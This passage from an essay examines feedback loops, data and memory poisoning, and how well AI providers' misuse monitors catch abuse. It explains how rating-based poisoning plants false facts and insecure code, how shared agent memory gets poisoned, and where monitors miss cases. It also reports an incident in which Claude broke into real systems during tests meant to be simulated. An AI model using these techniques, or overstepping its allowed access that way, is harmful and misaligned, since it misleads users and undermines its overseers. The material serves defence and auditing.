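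A chatbot's operator can't rely on the convergence result, because the loss of a large neural network does not have the required shape. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any one of the assumptions fails. The operator also doesn't know $\varepsilon$. It can check whether successive versions differ less and less, but it needs another way to tell whether they are approaching a good point.

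### Comparison groups and drift alarms

The most reliable way to detect a loop is to exclude a small part of the system from it. The bank could offer a random group of borrowers an interest rate that ignores the model's score. If 60% of the riskier borrowers in that group default, compared with 64.3% elsewhere, the model's influence accounts for the difference. The bank would need about 2,000 riskier borrowers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this gap. A police department could send a few patrols to randomly chosen areas. A chatbot company could give a small, random percentage of users a model that it never trains on ratings.

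With such groups, some borrowers get a worse rate than the model would have offered, and some patrols go to quiet streets. The groups can also become contaminated. If users of the main chatbot post its answers online and the comparison model later trains on those posts, the two groups will become more alike and the feedback loop's effect will look smaller than it is.

Many operators instead watch for drift, meaning a change in the data over time. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts cases into bins and compares each bin's share now with its share in a reference period:

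$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of cases in bin $i$ during the reference period and $a_i$ is the share now. Suppose the bank sorts applicants by predicted risk:

| Predicted risk | Reference share | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.137 |

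By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.137 would justify a closer look.

The PSI doesn't show why the bank's applicants changed. A recession could have made them riskier, or the bank's high interest rates could have damaged their credit records. If both moved the same number of people between bins, the PSI would be identical. Perdomo and colleagues point out that a feedback loop looks like an ordinary shift in the data, and that the usual response is to retrain. Retraining is sensible after a recession, but it may strengthen a loop. The bank could distinguish the two with a comparison group, because a recession would raise defaults among all borrowers, while a loop would raise them mainly among those whose loans the model priced.

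A drift alarm can also fail to go off while a feedback loop causes harm. Once the bank reaches its stable model, the data stops changing and the PSI falls to about zero (if the bank has updated its reference period), but the extra defaults continue. Drift monitoring can therefore show that something has changed, but a low reading is not evidence that there is no loop.

### Tay, and telling helpers from trolls

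People can also corrupt feedback deliberately. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, and users soon got it to post praise of Hitler and conspiracy theories about the 11 September attacks. Ethics Unwrapped's *IA y confianza* (2025), a University of Texas case study, says that Microsoft deleted the worst posts but had to take Tay offline in under 16 hours. A "repeat after me" feature made this easier for the trolls. Tay was therefore sometimes just repeating what users told it to say, which no filter on training data would have stopped.

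In 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot that it hoped to improve through conversations with users. Reviewers paid by Meta judged 31% of users' messages in a sample to be of poor quality, and 42% of those messages to be rude or inappropriate. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to learn from helpful users while ignoring trolls.

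The researchers built a test in which simulated users each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe. They then trained a classifier on the labels. Half the users were trolls, who typically gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A special type, "gaslight trolls", submitted only subtly harmful messages and always marked them safe. To find bad labels, the researchers trained models on part of the data and checked where the models' predictions disagreed with users' labels in the rest. They could then remove the suspicious labels, all labels from users with too many suspicious ones, or both.

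| Training data | Error with no trolls | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels removed | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users removed | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both removed | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| All troll data removed (ideal) | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helps because trolls tend to be repeat offenders, but banning users also loses the good labels that part-time trolls provide. The combined method came closest to the ideal against ordinary trolls, but only 54% of the examples it removed were ones it was meant to catch.

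All three kinds of removal made matters worse against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such subtle messages to counter the trolls' labels. Gaslight trolls would be a realistic threat to a chatbot, since someone who wants it to be offensive has little reason to mislabel harmless messages.

The researchers also tried a milder form of trust weighting, which averages how trustworthy an example looks with how trustworthy the same user's other examples look. With equal weights, a label that scores 0.6 from a user whose other labels average 0.2 would get 0.4. This method left 15% error against ordinary trolls but did no damage when there were no trolls. On 527 real BlenderBot 3 messages, it identified bad messages better than judging each one alone. But that test used an offensive-language classifier, so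 it doesn't show how well the method would detect polite users who submit false ratings.

### Planting false content through ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a user can teach a model a false fact by rating its replies, even though the user can't write them. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a chosen falsehood, then gives a thumbs-up only to those replies. If the company later trains on the ratings, the model may repeat the falsehood to people who never saw the attacker's prompts.

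The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them planted. On multiple-choice questions about an imaginary animal, it chose the false answer 65% of the time, up from 5%. In a test with false financial news, the number of planted ratings mattered much more than their share. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% before any poisoning. A large company therefore can't assume that honest users' ratings will outweigh an attacker's.

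The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, it went back to its original answers about both the animal and the news. Even with 5,000 planted ratings out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers in a preliminary test contained the falsehood. Insecure code was a worrying exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended programming answers after only 200 planted ratings. The researchers suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than making it accept a new fact. They describe a second training method's effect as comparable, but report far lower figures for it, 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones.

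These were small models, and commercial systems may have safeguards that the researchers could not test. Some feedback is harmful even without such a plan. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a real user jailbreaking a model and then praising its harmful replies. Training on this praise would reward the model for breaking its own rules.

### Limiting the damage from planted ratings

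Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, but their results suggest how an operator might use several. One defence is to limit how many ratings from each account can enter a round of training. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 20 accounts to plant 100 ratings. Most honest users would never reach the limit, since people rate so few replies. It would do little against a group with thousands of accounts, like those in the distillation campaigns, unless the operator also links the accounts and applies the limit to the whole cluster.

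Delaying training gives investigators time to find such clusters and remove their ratings before the model learns from them. Tay failed in less than a day, so a week's delay would give a company time to notice an attack of that kind. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves far less time. However, delay also means that the company trains on older, less useful feedback.

The operator can then test the retrained model for planted content. General ability tests can miss it. In the experiment where the researchers planted the false answers directly, the model that learned about the imaginary animal scored 62–63% on one of these tests both before and after. It is better to look for claims or coding habits that recur in the highly rated replies and test the old and new versions for them. Multiple-choice questions can give an early warning, because the attack affected those answers long before it affected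 open-ended ones. Programming needs its own tests because the attack can also introduce insecure code. An operator that finds planted content should restore the earlier version and retrain it without the suspect ratings.

### Planting false memories

Some agents keep notes between sessions, so an attacker can influence them without waiting for training. A false note may enter this memory through an ordinary request, a web page or another agent. If several users share the memory, one person's false note can affect the others. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) summarises two earlier studies of such attacks. In one, attackers succeeded at least 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned. In the other, they succeeded 76.8% of the time using only ordinary queries.

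Filters for malicious instructions may miss these notes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that many contain no instruction and look like valid facts or company policies. It recommends controlling what the agent may store, recording where each note came from, and checking notes again before use. In its tests, two agents ran on the same model, and the one with the more cautious storage policy was much harder to poison.

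*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a defence that gives each note a trust score before storing it, lowers the score as the note ages, and ignores notes that fall below a threshold. If the system judges only the text, a confident falsehood can earn a high score. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* therefore limits a note's trust to the lower of its content score and its source score. A persuasive claim that scores 0.9 but comes from a web page that scores 0.3 gets 0.3, rather than the 0.6 an average would give. The limit must still apply after another agent summarises the claim, or an attacker could raise the claim's score by passing it through a trusted agent.

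Trust in a source can also be misplaced. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) calls an agent that behaves well for a long time and then begins planting false notes the hardest attack to detect, because it requires comparing the agent's behaviour with its own history. The same patience would help someone attacking a system that weights ratings by each user's record. Stored notes are at least easier to repair than a trained model, because an operator that recorded their sources can delete everything from a bad one. (Attackers can also poison usage summaries, as the CLIOPATRA researchers did.)

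### What European and American rules make developers check

According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to deal with any feedback loops that remain. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. These rules would cover the bank's credit model but not a general chatbot that learns from thumbs-up ratings. Like the Act's logging rules, they do not yet apply.

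In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device get planned changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends including a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA's current version (2025) keeps all three. The guidance is not binding, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes, but the FDA reviews the plan before it authorises the device, and a change outside the plan may need a new application.

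| | EU, Article 15 | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops | Developers must reduce and mitigate them | Developers can make drift a trigger for retraining, and monitor performance in use |
| Poisoned data | Developers must take measures against it where appropriate | Developers explain how they collect and control new data |
| Test data | No particular method | Separate from the data used for training |
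| Comparison | No particular method | With the original device and the last modified version |
| Failed update | No particular procedure | Developers record the failure and do not release the update |

The FDA's approach gives engineers much clearer instructions than Article 15 does. In particular, comparing each update with the original device can expose gradual changes. If the software installs updates automatically, the developer must state this in the plan, and the FDA suggests limiting how much those updates can change the software. Article 15 lets developers choose their method but requires them to look for a problem that good test results can hide.

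Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which patients to scan, then retrains it on the results. The software's maker could keep its test data separate from its training data and still miss the feedback loop, because both would come only from patients the software had selected. An update could meet every target in its plan while the software continued to overlook the same kind of patient. To find those patients, the hospital would have to scan a small random sample of the patients the software had passed over.

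## Measuring how much misuse is caught

A misuse monitor has the same weakness as the hospital's software, because people seldom examine the cases it doesn't flag. A provider can count the accounts it banned but not the harmful accounts it missed, so it doesn't know the monitor's recall in real traffic.

Ban counts are hard to interpret. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts for fraud in spring and 2,000 in summer. Fraud may have doubled, or there may have been 5,000 fraudulent accounts in both seasons while the monitor's recall rose from 20% to 40%. Or the provider may have widened its rules and banned 1,000 accounts that it would have tolerated in spring. A jump in false alarms would raise the count too.

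A count of zero is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no use of its Fable and Mythos models for malicious hacking in the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it cites those models' safeguards as an explanation. The safeguards may well be the reason, but Anthropic would also have found none if its monitoring had missed the hacking.

Rao and colleagues list the lack of good "ground truth" data, meaning reliable labels for what really happened, as a barrier to checking whether a deployed system still works as intended. Such labels often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. Misuse monitoring has the same problem, because nobody labels the harmful exchanges that go undetected. A provider can still estimate how much it missed by planting test cases, auditing random traffic, comparing independent sources or working back from known harm.

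### Planted test cases

Staff or contractors can act out misuse on the live service without telling the monitoring team. If the monitor flags 150 of 200 planted cases, its recall on them is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 81%.

That interval accounts for chance but not for differences between planted and real misuse. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of crude scams and 20% of scams divided into innocent-looking requests. If half the planted scams are crude and half are divided, the measured recall is about 58%. If 90% of real scams are divided, the true recall is about 28%. Copying real operations makes the tests more realistic, but the provider can copy only operations that somebody has discovered.

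Planted cases of misuse are best at finding outright breakdowns, because they test the whole chain from classifier to reviewer. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for contractors' traffic for 11 months, and planting a few cases a day in that traffic would probably have revealed this almost immediately. The provider needs to keep a private list of the tests, or it may report a tester to the police and count the planted accounts in its ban statistics.

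### Random audits

The provider can also have people read a random sample of exchanges that the monitor did not flag. If they read 3,000 and find nothing harmful, the true rate is probably below about 0.1%. At exactly that rate, a sample of 3,000 would contain no harmful exchange only 5% of the time:

$$(1-0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

As a shortcut, the 95% upper limit after $n$ clean cases is about $3/n$.

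For the hypothetical provider with 10 million exchanges a day, an upper limit of 0.1% means there could be as many as 10,000 harmful exchanges a day. The actual number is 100, of which the monitor misses ten. Lowering the limit to 100 a day would require a sample of 300,000 exchanges, none of them harmful, which would take 25,000 hours to read at five minutes each.

Reading more of the exchanges that nearly triggered a flag reveals a good deal about misuse that narrowly escaped detection, but very little about misuse to which the classifier gives very low scores. Suppose 50,000 unflagged exchanges have fairly high scores, and reviewers read 5,000 of them and find one harmful case. That suggests about ten in the group. But if they also read 3,000 of the other 9.9 million exchanges and find no harmful cases, that larger group could still contain almost 10,000.

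The upper limit assumes that reviewers recognise all the harm they see. If they spot only half of it, the limit doubles to 0.2%. They would surely pass the fraud ring's invoice if they read it alone, so it makes sense to sample accounts as well as exchanges. The result also applies only to the sampled traffic, which may exclude customers with zero data retention.

### Overlap between independent sources

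Victims, journalists and other companies sometimes report accounts to a provider, and their tips can serve as a check on its classifiers. Suppose the classifiers find 400 fraudulent accounts in three months and outside tips identify 60, with 24 accounts on both lists. If the tips are a fair sample of all the fraud, the classifiers catch 24 out of 60, or 40%. Their 400 accounts would then be 40% of the total:

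$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{400\times 60}{24} = 1{,}000$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers found by each source and $m$ is the overlap. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a later catch. The provider knows of 436 accounts, so about 564 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because there are only 60 tips. The 95% interval for recall runs from about 29% to 53%, which puts the total between about 760 and 1,400.

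A bigger problem is that the two sources may find the same easy cases. In this invented example, both are better at finding blatant fraud than subtle fraud:

| Fraudulent accounts | Blatant | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Found by classifiers | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Reported in tips | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Found by both | 21 | 3 | 24 |

The provider sees the same 400, 60 and 24 as before and calculates a recall of 40%. The true figure is 400 out of 1,600, or 25%. Half the tips concern blatant fraud, but only a quarter of the fraud is blatant, so estimating the classifiers' recall from the tips gives too high a figure.

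Calculating separately for blatant and subtle accounts gives the right totals here, 400 and 1,200. But the second total depends on an overlap of three accounts. An overlap of two would have given 1,800, and an overlap of five would have given 720. The provider also has to know which differences between accounts matter.

Dependence can also make the recall estimate too low. If the provider bans an account as soon as a classifier flags it, the fraudster may never reach a victim who could complain, which reduces the overlap between flags and tips. Some misuse can't produce a tip. A person who studies alone how to make a weapon has no victim yet, so neither the tips nor any calculation based on them would include that person.

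### Working back from known harm

Police investigations and victims' complaints reveal some harm whether or not a monitor flagged it. The provider can then search its logs for the people responsible and check whether and when it flagged them. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second ChatGPT account in roughly this way, after the police had named her.

Public warnings about scams can also help a provider measure how much misuse it catches. In August 2025 the FBI warned about fake law firms that offered to recover money for fraud victims and then defrauded them again. OpenAI later said it had banned accounts behind this scam. The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from the victims. A provider could take the names and websites in such a warning, find the matching accounts, and work out what share of them it had already flagged.

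Short retention periods make recall harder to measure, because victims may take months to complain and the logs may be gone by then. Suppose a provider learns of 50 frauds that used its model but has logs for only 30 of them, and its monitor flagged 12 of those 30. Recall is 40% among the frauds it can trace, but could be anywhere from 24% to 64% among all 50, depending on how many of the other 20 the monitor flagged.

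Known harm is also a skewed sample. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which favours dramatic cases. A fraud that the monitor stopped at the first message leaves no victim and no police report, so this method does not count it as caught. The method is therefore more useful for explaining particular misses than for producing an overall figure.

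### Delays and misses in real cases

Recall depends on how long the monitor has to work. A monitor with a 10% chance each week of catching an operation will catch 34% of operations within four weeks and 75% within 13. A provider should therefore report recall within a set time, such as a day, a week or a month. The average delay before detection is misleading because it leaves out the operations the monitor never caught.

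Company threat reports give some evidence of delays in catching misuse. Anthropic describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, who stole AI keys from their victims. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In its account of the key, Anthropic doesn't explain what ended the misuse or who first noticed it.

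Three weeks is a very long time in a hacking case. One attacker in the same group of cases went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A monitor that caught every such operation within a week would have perfect recall but still be too late for most of the victims.

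The companies don't always say how an investigation began. Anthropic reported on a Russian espionage group that had targeted more than 20 organisations, but didn't say how long the operation lasted or what first alerted the company. OpenAI left out the same details in its accounts of the fake law firms and of a fake dating agency run from Cambodia. In other cases, the starting point is known. A blocked request led Anthropic to the covert platform for virologists, and an automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account.

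These examples can't show how often each kind of alarm comes first, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as notable and novel, not typical. The damage can be uncertain even after a company finds an operation. The dating scam's operators appeared to be talking to hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT and could not verify their figures.

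The clearest published example of a missed case involves the behaviour of models, not users. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for occasions when Claude had broken into real systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulated. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three, but the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed some. Anthropic came across the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for the non-profit evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

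Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four cases is encouraging, but four is a small test. A search with a recall of 47% would find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the incidents when it designed the search, so they were easier to find than unfamiliar ones would have been. More generally, a provider monitoring for misuse can get a reassuring result from a search that did not cover the relevant records.

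### Turning safeguard tests into a risk estimate

Red-teaming measures how long invited testers take to defeat a safeguard, and benchmarks measure how well monitors judge sessions that researchers wrote or simulated. Neither can supply the missing field results, because neither counts real criminals. But a provider can combine these laboratory tests with assumptions about criminals to estimate how much harm its model adds.

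The result can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue either that the model isn't capable of giving dangerous help or that it is capable but safeguards keep the risk low.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through a hypothetical developer's argument about its safeguards. Three of the six authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the paper builds on the institute's principles for evaluating safeguards. Under these principles, a developer specifies the threat, describes its safeguards, tests them and turns the results into an argument. The example concerns novices with less than $30,000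 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The developer begins with a set of harmful requests that covers what someone trying to misuse the model would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). The developer then plots how many requests each red-teamer got the model to fulfill over time.

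Bans would interrupt this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. When testers would have lost an account, the developer tells them, lets them continue and adds time to their score. A different team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. If an attacker would lose three accounts and need four days to replace each, bans add 12 days.

Suppose an attacker needs answers to $r$ requests and could put $Q$ requests a day to a model without safeguards. Let $E(r)$ be the extra time spent evading safeguards, including bans. Then

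$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$ without safeguards and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ is the chance with them. If 60 requests at two a day take 30 days, and evasion takes another 60, an attacker has the same chance of success after 90 days with safeguards as after 30 without.

Many people will give up before then. The expected harm per year is

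$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts, $D$ is the damage from each success and $f_T$ describes how long people persist. The developer calculates $R$ with the safeguarded model and subtracts the $R$ for a world without the model. In this invented example, each day of useful work costs two days of evasion:

| Time before giving up | Attempts per year | Success without the model | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
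|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30 | 0.4% | 5% | 1% |
| 180 days | 10 | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| Expected successes | | 0.32 | 2.90 | 0.60 |

The model adds 2.58 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.28 with them, a reduction of 89%. The developer would multiply the 0.28 by the damage per attack and compare the result with the limit it had set.

The estimated added risk is sensitive to both the test results and the developer's estimate of the time to a ban. If evasion took half as long, the added risk would more than triple, assuming success rates rise steadily between the values in the table. If the monitor has lower recall against real attackers than against red-teamers, real attackers will lose fewer accounts and finish sooner. Planting test cases on the live service could help check this.

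Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. The simulated risk takes about three months to pass the limit, because novices still need time to carry out their plans. The hypothetical developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time. But the researchers assume the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic if it makes the news. They say their approach doesn't yet work for threats that unfold much faster, and the three-hour cloud takeover is one example.

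A one-month deadline also helps only if the developer notices the failure. One reason the example safety case gives for expecting safeguards to stay in place is that no outsider is likely to be both able and willing to remove them, but no outsider caused Anthropic's 11-month gap. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), discovering the gap led the company to raise its earlier rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". A real safety case would need evidence that the safeguards were running on all the traffic they were meant to cover.

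Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Developers can choose cautious values for these inputs, but overly cautious values will cause repeated false warnings. The model is most useful for showing which assumption the conclusion depends on, so that someone can test it.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders have few ways to test a provider's claims about the misuse it catches. Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring methods, little tracking of whether users break providers' terms, and weak incentives for companies to report incidents. One workshop participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal checks on compliance when there were so many failures.

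The closest thing to an outside check so far concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They called Anthropic's report (2026) "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

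The reviewers had read an internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This shows that a public account can make monitoring look better than it is, even when the company has said nothing false, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's misuse monitoring is weak.

The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report and so could not draw their own sample of the logs. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

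METR has since gained much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team could see much of what employees see, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions to the team's reports but could not veto them. The update says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company.

Giving outside reviewers access to evidence doesn't guarantee that the public will see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which findings depended on redacted material. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, and Anthropic worried that publishing the evidence would help competitors. Anthropic could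 similarly argue that publishing evidence about misuse monitoring would help criminals.

To check misuse monitoring properly, an outside evaluator would need to be able to:

- plant test cases without warning the monitoring team
- draw random samples of unflagged traffic and read them under privacy controls
- see when each safeguard was running and which customers it covered
- see the dates and the source of the first alarm for every confirmed case, including unpublished ones
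- compare ban counts with changes in the rules, successful appeals and total traffic.

Random samples would have to exclude customers with zero data retention, unless those customers agreed to take part or the evaluator's software could run where their text is stored. Planted cases would work even under zero data retention, because the evaluator would own the test accounts and could keep its own copy of every exchange.

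The evaluator could then publish recall for each broad kind of misuse, with its uncertainty and the time allowed for detection. Very detailed results would help criminals avoid detection. For example, a fraudster who learned that a monitor catches 80% of fake invoices but only 15% of romance scams could switch to romance scams. Publishing a range for fraud as a whole, and giving the details only to the provider, would avoid most of that risk.
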